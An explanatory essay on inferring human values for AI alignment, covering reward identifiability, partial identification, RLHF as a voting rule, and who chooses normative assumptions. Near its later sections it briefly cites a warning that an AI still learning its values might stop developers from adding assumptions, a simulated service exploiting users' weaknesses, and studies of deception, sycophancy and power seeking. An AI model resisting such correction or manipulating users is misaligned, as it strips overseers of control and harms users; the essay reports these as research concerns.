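Setting the free collection at 0 is an anchor, the kind of assumption on which Kang disagrees with Rawat and Rust. Staying at home already sets the zero point, so the anchor implies that she enjoys the free collection no more than an afternoon at home. If the collection's true value is 2, the model overestimates her chance of setting out by a factor of almost five.

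A similar failure occurs in robotics. Rawat and Rust describe an imitation method whose learned reward depends on how the robot's body moved during training. When researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant, the program trained this way failed completely. A program trained with adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from the shaping terms, found a new way to crawl. The separation is guaranteed only under the restrictive conditions described earlier, but it worked well enough in this test.

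### Predictions that don't depend on the normalization

Other predictions are the same for every compatible reward function. Shaping can't change the difference in value between two policies in an unchanged environment, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also proves. In the museum example, we can compare visiting the exhibition every free day with always staying at home. In all three rows of the table, the walk and the exhibition together are worth 0.69 more than staying at home. A researcher who wants only this comparison can use the log π rewards without an anchor.

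Some predictions about behaviour are also the same under all three reward functions. Suppose the museum introduces a fee for the exhibition that lowers its reward by 1. The exhibition and the free collection are then equally attractive, so she chooses each half the time. The value of being at the museum falls by 0.62 in every row, and the log-odds of setting out fall from 1 to 0.38. All three reward functions therefore predict that she will go to the museum on 59% of free days. The prediction requires knowing how much the fee matters to her in units of reward, which a researcher might estimate from earlier price changes.

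The fee and the closure have different effects because shaping terms cancel along any path she could already take. A fee changes a path's total reward by a known amount, and the shaping terms still cancel. Closing the museum cuts the path short, so the higher reward for the art no longer offsets what shaping subtracted from the walk. The proof about policy values also doesn't cover new discount factors or conclusions drawn from the individual rewards.

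Governments rely on such predictions, so economists have studied which ones are safe. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences under a high tax on new cars that had hardly changed, then used those preferences to predict the effects of lower rates. They also cite a 2021 paper by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues, who found that predictions can be sensitive to the assumptions used to identify the reward, but important classes of them are not.

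A single application can include both kinds of prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, which sets the reward for giving up a story at 0 after every episode. This anchor is wrong if readers mind stopping at a cliffhanger more than stopping after a dull chapter. That mistake wouldn't affect a prediction about a simple price change, as with the exhibition, but it might affect a prediction about rearranging the episodes, because rearranging them changes which episode comes next.

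### Reporting everything the data allow

A researcher can report all the answers that fit the data instead of choosing one. Economists call this partial identification, and much of it goes back to Charles Manski's work. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey, and 60% of those who answer have jobs. If none of the people who didn't answer have jobs, the employment rate is 48%, and if all of them do, it is 68%. The usual figure of 60% assumes that the people who didn't answer are like those who did.

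Manski's law of decreasing credibility holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The museum example shows what each assumption gains in return:

| Assumed reward for the free collection | Chance that she sets out if the museum is closed |
|---|---|
| Could be anything | 0–100% |
| At least 0 | 0–42% |
| Between 0 and 2 | 9–42% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 21–42% |
| Exactly 0 | 42% |

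The same data support every row. Someone who assumes only that she likes the free collection at least as much as staying home can still rule out anything above 42%.

Robust Bayesian analysis applies the same idea to priors. It repeats the calculation with a range of reasonable priors and reports how much the results vary. In the earlier example, a single measurement of x + 2y gives a reading of 4, and the prior gives x and y a variance of 1 each. Suppose the prior mean of y is 0, but experts disagree about the prior mean of x, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

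| Variance of the noise | Estimate of x + 2y | Estimate of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 to 3.50 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.992 to 3.994 | 0.80 to 1.60 |

A more accurate instrument almost eliminates the disagreement about x + 2y but hardly reduces the disagreement about x. If better data of the same kind would bring the estimates together, the data can determine the answer. Otherwise, the prior is determining it.

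Uncertainty calculated with a single prior can miss errors that the prior itself introduces. Many imaging programs produce a set of reconstructions and treat a feature as doubtful if it varies between them. Iagaru and colleagues warn that this measure is reliable only if the program generates images like those that really occur. If every image it generates contains the same false structure, that structure will look certain.

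### When the set is too wide

One objection is that a range such as 0–100% is useless to anyone who has to act. The objection is especially serious for human values. The ranges above all assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational. If the planner could be anything, every reward function would fit the person's behavior, including the reverse of what the person seems to want, so reporting the whole set would give no information about what to do.

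One reply is that many decisions don't need a single answer. The exhibition scores 0.69 higher than staying at home under every reward function that fits, so a machine can choose between those two without an estimate of how much she values the walk.

When the compatible reward functions differ on which option is best, a machine can limit its regret, or missed reward. Manski has recommended this approach for decisions under partial identification. Suppose the museum is closed, the free collection is worth between −1 and 2 to her, and a machine must suggest either the walk or staying at home. The walk is then worth between −2.31 and 0.69. She could miss out on as much as 2.31 if the machine suggests the walk, but at most 0.69 if it suggests staying at home, so it should suggest staying at home. But if the free collection could be worth as little as −4, the walk could be worth as much as 3.69,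 and the machine should suggest the walk instead. Limiting regret avoids choosing a single reward function, but somebody still has to set the limits on the possible rewards.

Critics may also point out the risk that people will ignore a wide range or pick whichever end suits them. A single number carries the same risk, because an analyst can choose the anchor that gives the preferred result, and nobody else sees that there was a choice. A wide range also shows where new data would help. Iagaru and colleagues reach the same conclusion for images, where the only way to shrink the feasible set is to change what the scanner measures or what counts as a realistic image.

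### Separating the data from the assumptions

A researcher could combine these methods into the following procedure.

1. Work out what the data can't show before fitting anything. In a linear problem this is the null space of the forward map, and for Boltzmann-rational behaviour it is potential shaping. If no formula is available, search for answers that fit equally well but are as far apart as possible.

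2. Split the answer. For an image, calculate H⁺Hθ and subtract it from θ. For a reward function, subtract (1/β) log π(a|s). What remains is the shaping term, f(s) − γE[f(s′)].

3. Change the regularizer while keeping the fit the same. For rewards this is cheap, because *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that anyone who has one compatible reward function can convert it to a different normalization without repeating the original inference.

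4. Check each conclusion separately. If it holds for every version, report it as a finding. If it doesn't, report the range and name the assumption that would narrow it. Bhadra and colleagues do something similar for images by filtering their maps to keep only false structures that might affect a particular task, such as a diagnosis.

5. Test the method on simulated cases that break the assumption. For example, simulate a person who loves walking and dislikes museums, and see what rewards the method gives her. The children's scans served this purpose for the network trained on adults.

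6. Vary the forward map, because the earlier steps take it for granted. If the free collection is worth between 0 and 2 and β is 1, she sets out for the closed museum 9–42% of the time. If β could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the range widens to 1–42%. State which planners the analysis allowed.

7. Collect data of a different kind for the conclusions that matter and still vary. Here the researcher could record what the commuter does on days when she knows the museum is closed. If she goes for the walk on 9% of those days and β is 1, the walk is worth −2.31, the free collection 2 and the exhibition 3, provided that she values the walk the same on both kinds of day.

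## Who chooses the assumptions?

Separating the data from the assumptions shows which conclusions depend on the assumptions chosen. When a machine has to act and nobody can collect better data, someone still has to choose them. For language models, that is usually the developer, and some of the choices look like routine engineering.

### Choices in current practice

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats RLHF as a way of making collective decisions from annotators' comparisons of answers. The table lists five choices that RLHF involves.

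| Choice | Common default | What the default assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How annotators decide | The Boltzmann formula, known here as the Bradley–Terry model | They share one reward function and make random mistakes |
| How to combine annotators | One reward for everyone, often after a majority vote on each comparison | Disagreement is noise |
| Which answers to compare | Samples from a language model | It doesn't matter how many versions of an answer turn up |
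| Which principles to apply | A short list, such as "helpful, honest and harmless" | The list covers what matters, and someone can settle conflicts within it |
| Where training starts | The developer's own model after pretraining and some fine-tuning | Its existing habits are a good starting point |

The developer makes all five choices. Annotators supply the comparisons but don't decide how to combine them. In a 2022 paper on training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not with human values more broadly (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*).

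Written principles make some of the choices visible. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a list of principles, called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must first combine different people's views to write such a list, and then use discretion when two principles conflict. One company's choices can also spread to others. Smart and colleagues found that many researchers adopt Anthropic's "helpful, honest, harmless" list or train on its public dataset.

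### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad that her parents oppose. Answer A advises her to follow her own wishes, and answer B advises her to put her family first. Answer C gives the same advice as B in clumsier words. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | to B | to C | Average | Fitted reward |
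|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most annotators prefer A to each of the other answers, but the reward model scores B highest. The averages in the table are Borda counts, from the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning always ranks answers by their Borda counts when annotators differ in ways the model's data doesn't record.

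The proof sets the derivative of the fitting error to zero. At that point, the predicted share of people who prefer an answer, averaged over the other answers, must equal the average in the data. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A and 82% prefer B to C. These average to the correct 70%, although only 40% of people prefer B to A. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted average, so the rewards follow the same order as the Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a Tikhonov penalty to make the rewards unique, but the ranking is the same for every positive λ, so no regularization strength would put A first.

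If the developer takes a majority vote on each comparison before fitting, A wins instead. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, and that it amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. Here the vote determines whether the chatbot tells people to put themselves or their families first, though an engineer might think of it as data cleaning.

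B also wins only because C, a worse copy of B, is included. Without C, the reward model would favour A by 60% to 40%. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, and how many end up in the data has little to do with what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to define which answers count as close.

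The starting model matters too. Suppose it gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and never gives C. Training on the fitted rewards raises B's share to only 25% with a KL penalty of λ = 1, but to 84% with λ = 0.1.

Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A would win.

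These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models are more restricted, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank C above B even when everyone prefers B to C. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites an opposing result that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, in which case the majority on each pair is one person's opinion.

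### Votes and strength of feeling

A majority can also be wrong about what would do the most good. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

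Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of reward from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. On average, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If the 20% gained only 1, the average would be −0.6. Both cases produce the same comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons like these. They don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

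They found a similar conflict in Anthropic's public dataset, where half the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Correct about helpfulness |
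|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, scoring each answer near its worst plausible value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wide when the two kinds of annotator disagree, so scoring by its low end penalizes answers that are helpful but harmful. Someone again chooses how far down the range to set the score.

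Better questions can supply some of the missing information. If half of a population strongly prefers one answer and half strongly prefers the other, a single comparison per person gives the same 50% split as a population that doesn't care. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations, because people with strong preferences would repeat their choice and indifferent people would switch half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population.

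This still doesn't determine what to do with the preferences. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's rewards ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Mathematicians can compare rules once somebody has chosen the aim. If the aim is a high average reward, Nash learning from human feedback has about the smallest worst-case loss possible when each annotator makes one comparison. This method looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. In the example of the job abroad, it would always give A.

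*Differential Voting* (2026) shows how to build several voting rules into the training of a reward model, and cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings has all the properties we might want. The Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, but it can fail to pick an answer that beats every other head-to-head, as it did with A. The Copeland rule avoids that failure, but an irrelevant third option can still change how it orders two answers. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference learning uses a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

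### Whose values do researchers assume?

Some researchers claim neutrality. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper that describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. To find out how common this attitude is, they reviewed 94 papers on value alignment published from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% don't name a specific group whose values an AI system should follow. Only 29 papers give the number of human raters, which is usually below 100.

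Most of the papers treat values as preferences partly because Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite four well-known papers on learning from human feedback. Pairs of their readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but their average kappa was only 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when nearly all papers get the same answer, so this doesn't refute the 79% figure. The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is weaker, since readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

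Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards replacing human raters with language models. A language model's judgments depend on how its developer trained it, so a company that uses one as a rater may adopt another company's choices without knowing what they were.

### Kinds of normative assumption

Besides choosing how to combine people's preferences, developers have to decide what counts as one person's preference. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes several kinds of normative assumption that could settle this. We can illustrate them with the smoker who says he wants to quit.

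- **Shared readings of emotion.** If he looks miserable after a coughing fit, we assume that he dislikes it. Gorman and Armstrong's own example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing.
- **Rankings among a person's own preferences.** He wants a cigarette now and wants to be healthy later. An observer might assume that long-term plans outrank cravings, or that moral values outrank tastes.
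- **Idealizations.** Perhaps he would try to quit if he weren't afraid of failing. An observer who removes that fear is describing what an improved version of him would want.
- **Extensions to new situations.** If someone invents a harmless cigarette, his past behaviour doesn't show whether he would still want to quit.

People disagree about some of these assumptions more than others. Almost anyone would accept the reading of the coughing fit, but removing someone's fears or prejudices requires judging which of their attitudes are really their own.

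Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and they expect programmers to find them by trial and error. Programmers may also add assumptions without noticing, when they label data in a way that seems obvious to them or correct "obvious" mistakes in a program.

What seems obvious depends on who is asked and how. Besides the disagreements between Americans and Indians and over the Allais paradox, Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that basic intuitions about rationality differ between cultures, and that changing the order of survey questions changes how people assess their own values. People also don't notice some of their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of someone's values and biases also contains information about the writer's culture and personality, and about how the question was put.

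### From underdetermination to values

Philosophers of science have a general argument that evidence alone can't make such choices. We can set it out in four steps.

1. The data don't select a hypothesis, because many hypotheses fit the same data.
2. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to choose among them.
3. Evidence alone doesn't select the bias, because we need some bias to draw conclusions from the evidence.
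4. So something besides evidence has to select it, and this includes values such as fairness or the avoidance of harm.

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, supports the argument with a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose we want to predict whether the commuter will take the canal or the street on each of two future days. If all four possible sequences are equally likely, any prediction gets one day right on average, whether it follows her past habits or contradicts them. Dotan concludes that predictive accuracy can't favour one theory over another. She adds that a preference for simplicity, for example, is then hard to justify purely as a way of finding the truth, and that the natural solution is to use other kinds of values.

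One objection is that treating all sequences as equally likely is itself a strong assumption. We could instead treat the number of canal days (zero, one or two) as equally likely, and split the probability of one canal day evenly between its two orders. A canal day then raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. Both approaches give equal probability to each possibility they count, but only the second lets her use past days to predict future ones.

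Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, raise a different objection, that the theorems treat an algorithm as a map from data to conclusions with its bias built in. Many standard algorithms instead take a model of the problem from the user, so we can show that they work well if the model is right without claiming that they work everywhere. This justifies the algorithms, but for human values, somebody still has to supply a model that includes the planner.

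*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling simplicity a value, because a scientist isn't free to prefer simple theories the way a person is free to become a vegetarian. Simplicity is a criterion that has to be justified by showing that it leads to the truth. Good predictions can justify it in physics, but not among compatible planner-reward pairs, which all predict the same behaviour. The third step of the argument is therefore stronger for human values than for science in general. For human values, it also doesn't depend on Dotan's theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't require all hypotheses to be equally likely.

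If the evidence doesn't settle a choice, it doesn't follow that values do. People may instead choose out of habit or for practical reasons, as when engineers use LoRA to save computing power.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values ought to play a part. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance that the smoker really wants to quit, and it could cancel his cigarette order. Cancelling does him 1 unit of good if he does want to quit. If he doesn't, and cancelling does him 1 unit of harm, the program should cancel whenever the probability is above 50%. If the harm is 9 units, it should cancel only when the probability is above 90%. At 80%, the program should therefore cancel the order in the first case but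 not in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

Critics of Rudner answer that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to others. A researcher who publishes a range of possible rewards does the same. A program that acts on its own can't leave the decision to others, so its developer has to set the threshold in advance. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies underdetermination and Rudner's concern about mistakes to machine learning, and argues that values affect design choices inside the program as well as the data and how people use the results.

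### Who could choose?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Developers, users, regulators and people affected by the system may all answer differently, so he treats alignment as more a matter of governance than of engineering.

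Developers have the advantage of being able to test what each setting does, but their interests may differ from their users'. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that picks one of 1,000 videos each day for a user with preferences and weaknesses, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. When a program was given both and tried to get users to finish the video, they did so about 77% of the time. When a program picked what they would most enjoy, they finished about 46% of the time. By the researchers' measure, which counts what else users could have done with the time, the first program left them worse off than if they hadn't watched (−2.4 on average) and the second left them better off (+3). The researchers chose the simulation's numbers, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on a real service. But it shows why a company that earns money from viewing shouldn't be the only one to decide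 that people want whatever they watch.

A person seems to be the right judge of whether a craving or a plan matters more to her. But her answer may depend on how someone asks the question, and if thousands of people share one model, she can't set its assumptions for everyone else.

Psychologists and economists know more than most people about systematic mistakes. They can show that someone discounts the future hyperbolically, or calculate what an assumption implies for a particular group. But their expertise doesn't determine whether a person's patient or impatient preferences should take priority.

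When a system affects everyone, public decisions about it have more legitimacy. But the result of a vote depends on the voting rule, and a majority with little at stake can outvote the people with the most to lose, as the high-income students did. Deliberation could help if those students heard why the grant matters to others. But it can also change what people want, and then somebody has to decide whether to count their earlier or later views.

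Regulators could require developers to publish their defaults, test them on the groups most affected and give people a way to challenge them. Governments sometimes rely on the developer's word. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because Anthropic claimed that its method is value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated.

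Who should choose depends on the assumption. It makes sense to let people rank their own preferences and to ask experts which biases are common. How to combine different people's preferences is a public question, and developers have no special authority over it, even though they now answer it by default.

### Choosing how to choose

If the public should decide how to combine preferences, somebody still has to choose the voting procedure. Suppose the annotators in the job-abroad example vote on whether to use the Borda count or the Copeland rule. The 60% who prefer answer A vote for Copeland, which gives them A, and the other 40% vote for Borda. Copeland wins if a simple majority is enough. But if changing the existing rule takes a two-thirds majority, neither side can change it, and the chatbot's advice depends on which rule the developer installed first. Choosing between a simple majority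 and two-thirds requires another procedure, which also has to be chosen, and so on without end.

One reply is that we often don't need to go further back, because different procedures agree. Everybody prefers B to C, so both the Borda count and the Copeland rule rank B higher. Developers could run several rules and call for a public decision only where the results differ. This reduces the number of disputes, but someone still has to decide which rules to include.

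We could also look for a procedure that selects itself when used to choose among procedures. Simple majority voting did so here, because a majority preferred the majority-based rule. This is a weak test, since a dictator would also choose dictatorship.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, a method with no fixed starting point in which we adjust our general principles and our judgments about particular cases until they fit together. For example, someone who believes in majority rule but thinks the low-income students were treated unfairly might add a protection for minorities. Two people who start with different judgments may end with different principles. Armstrong and Mindermann also include reflective equilibrium among the proposals that are still too vague and disputed to give a machine a reward function.

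LaCroix doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment once and for all, and wants institutions in which affected people can keep contesting the objectives. A provisional choice needs less justification than a permanent one, because people can correct it when they see what it does. Countries deal with the same regress by starting with an imperfect constitution and amending it.

This works only if people can still change the system later. Gorman and Armstrong warn that a powerful AI system that is still learning its values might try to stop its developers from adding further assumptions. If it succeeded, the people who chose the first assumptions would have decided for everyone who came later.

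## Does adding assumptions solve an alignment problem or replace it?

People can correct a bad assumption only if they can find out that it is wrong. Engineers can check a scanner with a phantom, a test object whose contents they know. Nobody knows a person's values in this way, so a test of value inference needs a substitute for the phantom.

### Substitutes for the phantom

Simulated people are the most common substitute. A researcher writes a reward function, generates behaviour from it and checks whether the method recovers it. This shows whether the method can invert a given planner, but not whether real people plan that way, because the researcher wrote the planner too. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) describes a similar limit in robotics. A well-known program moved toy blocks in a world stored inside the computer. Its description of that world was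 complete and accurate, so whatever it proved was true of the blocks. A robot in a real room has to keep revising its description when the room turns out to differ from it.

Tasks with known goals use real people, but people may pursue their own goals differently, as we saw with calibrating β. Such tasks also cover only goals that somebody can write down, and we infer values from behaviour mainly because people find them hard to write down. Engineers who test scanners on plastic phantoms face a similar gap, since a phantom differs from living tissue, but they can also compare scans with what surgeons find.

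We could also act on the inferred values and later ask the person whether she approves, but her answer is more behaviour, so we would need a planner to interpret it too. The timing of the question also matters. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that an intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people settle beforehand which one counts, they can call almost any harmful result unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The invention could have matched everyone's intentions at the time, but if transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on outcomes would reclassify the system as misaligned. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an action on what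 people could have known when they took it. Later approval can serve as a test only if the researcher decides in advance what to ask, when to ask it and what the person should know by then.

Even then the test may be too easy to pass. Suppose a machine advises half of a large group, chosen at random, to take a job abroad and advises the rest to stay at home. Everyone follows the advice, and a year later 80% of each half approve of it. The machine seems to be right 80% of the time, but because the two halves are alike, at least 60% of people (80 + 80 − 100) would have approved of whichever advice they got. Their approval doesn't show which option they valued more.

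### Preferences that people construct

There may be no phantom for human preferences, because people may have no fixed preferences for it to copy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic facts about a person. People construct them from their reasons and values, often when they face a choice. The paper draws on the work of psychologists including Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who are known for experiments on preference reversals. In these experiments, many people choose a safer bet over a riskier one with a larger prize, but name a higher price for the riskier bet when asked what each is worth.

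Suppose someone chooses the safer bet 73% of the time but gives the riskier bet the higher price 73% of the time. If we apply the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to both kinds of answer, her choices imply that the safer bet is worth 1 more than the riskier one, and her prices imply that it is worth 1 less. With equally many answers of each kind, the best single estimate of the difference is 0, which wrongly predicts 50% for both questions. Asking her more often only makes the contradiction clearer. No single value fits both kinds of answer, so existence fails, as it did with x + y = 2 and x + y = 3. A penalty would still return a stable answer, but not a more accurate account of what she prefers.

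Tan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or health, then weighs the standards against each other if she can, and then decides. The second stage may fail. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal for her, a slightly higher income in the second country would settle the choice, but it may not if she can't compare them. They cite experiments that found such incomplete preferences in people. A reward function can't represent these preferences because it gives each option a number, which means any two options must be either ranked or tied.

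Realists about preferences reply that unstable answers don't prove that the values behind them are unstable. A bathroom scale may show different weights on carpet and on tile, but the person standing on it still has a weight. On this view, the wording of a question is part of the forward map, and a good model of its effect would let us correct for it. Realists can also point out that these effects have limits, since the last digits of a social security number changed what people would pay for chocolate, but it's hard to imagine digits that would make someone pay a month's salary for it. Even in Tan and colleagues' account, people construct their preferences from values, and an observer could try to recover those values.

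The realist reply is most convincing when all of a person's values favour the same option, because how she weighs them then matters little. It is weaker when they conflict, because we can know that she values both freedom and security without knowing how she would trade one for the other. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by asking people the same thing in several ways, giving them time and information, and checking whether each person's answers converge. If a person settles on the same answer whichever question comes first, realists have a good case that her preference existed before she was asked, but if her answer depends on the order, the questioning helped to create it.

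Tan and colleagues also suggest replacing the simplicity prior with an assumption called resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. Acting out of habit, for example, saves the time and effort of planning. An observer who adopts this assumption gives more weight to planners that would make sense for someone with those limits. Tan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. It would count against the reversed pair, since working hard to get the opposite of what you want is a poor use of limited effort. But resource rationality is itself a normative assumption, because it presumes that people's behaviour broadly serves their goals. It also counts decisions made after long deliberation as better evidence of what people want, and someone who thinks that people often talk themselves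 out of what they really want would disagree.

### When the inference changes the person

Values can also change while a system is inferring them, and the system may cause the change. Großmann calls this performative target shift and gives the example that talking to AI systems every day may make people more willing to let them act on their own.

Consider a film service that estimates how many hours of thrillers a woman wants each week and recommends that many. Left alone, she would want 2 hours, but each hour the service recommends makes her want half an hour more. If r is the recommendation and v is what she wants, then

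v = 2 + r/2

The service starts by recommending 2 hours, so she wants 3. It then recommends 3, and she wants 3.5. Both numbers approach 4, where the recommendation matches her wishes. A researcher who checked the service at that point would find no error, although she wants twice as many hours as she would without the service.

Now suppose the service adds a Tikhonov penalty and picks the r that minimizes (r − v)² + λr² with λ = 1. This halves every estimate, so r = v/2 and v = 2 + v/4. She ends up wanting about 2.67 hours. The penalty has changed what she wants as well as the estimate. This can't happen with a scan, because the engineer's choice of λ doesn't affect the patient's tissue.

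We can't assume that 2 hours is the right answer, because the service may have distorted her taste or introduced her to something she would always have loved. Her behaviour can't confirm that her earlier wishes are the real ones, so treating them that way requires another assumption.

### Ill-posed, ill-structured and wicked problems

Regularization requires a forward map, a set of possible answers and a measure of how badly each one fits the data. Inferring rewards from choices meets these conditions once an observer has assumed a planner, but many other alignment problems don't.

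Simon lists six features of a well-structured problem. They include a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution, a way to represent every state the solver might consider, and an accurate description of how actions change the world. All of this must take a practicable amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. An architect designing an original house starts with a budget and a rough number of rooms, but has no definite test of a good house and no complete list of possible shapes and materials. He makes progress by turning parts of the job into well-structured problems, such as choosing a heating system that keeps the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. The order of the work also affects the result, much as the starting point of gradient descent affects the answer even if nobody meant it to. Designing the façade before the floor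 plan leads to a different house than designing the floor plan first.

Simon argues that the problems the world presents are generally ill-structured until someone formalizes them. Even chess is an example, because although a best move exists in principle, no computer of his time could find it. Programs instead maximized an approximate score for each position, so in effect they played an approximate kind of chess. An opponent's reply could correct them by showing that the score had been misleading.

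In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) describe a harder class of problems in social policy, which they call "wicked". They argue that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy can't be correct or false the way a calculation can. They add that it makes no sense to talk about "optimal solutions" without first imposing severe qualifications.

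The canal path on the commuter's route could give rise to all three kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Example | What is missing | What regularization can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed | Infer from people's walks how much they value the path | Data that single out one stable answer | Select an answer, which is as credible as the penalty |
| Ill-structured | Design a better path | A test of success and a full list of options | Help with parts of the design once someone has defined them |
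| Wicked | Decide whether the path should serve walkers, cyclists or boat owners | Agreement on what "better" means | Return an answer, while the dispute moves to the penalty |

A city could assign weights to walkers' travel time and boat owners' moorings, then calculate a unique plan that changes little when the survey data change. This would satisfy Hadamard's conditions, but cyclists who objected to the plan would now object to the weights. In alignment, inferring one person's rewards when their planner is known is an ill-posed problem, designing a good assistant is an ill-structured one, and deciding whose values it should serve is a wicked one.

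A reward function doesn't have to settle every case in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which almost never cover every situation. A contract to deliver peas on a set date doesn't mention hurricanes, but a court can infer that the parties didn't mean to require delivery after one had destroyed the crop. Law and custom supply the missing terms. Parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. A regularizer fills every gap with the same rule, whereas a machine built like a good contractor would recognize some gaps and look outside its reward function for how to fill them. This works only if the machine recognizes the gap before it takes an irreversible action.

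### Turning a research question into a task

Deciding whether an AI system is safe is an ill-structured problem. Researchers usually make it manageable by choosing a dataset of test cases, a score, and a threat model, which states what an attacker could do or how the system might fail. In the terms of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), these choices replace a fuzzy task, where experts may disagree about what a good answer is, with a crisp one, where they can verify success.

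None of these papers uses the term regularization for this, and the comparison is looser here than it was for inferring rewards. As λ goes to zero, Tikhonov's method still converges to a solution of the original equations, the one with the lowest penalty. A dataset has no parameter like λ that can be reduced to recover the original problem, and a system can get a perfect score on the dataset while the original question remains open.

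Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much AI agents can do once someone has made the question crisp. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared their results. On each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

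(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

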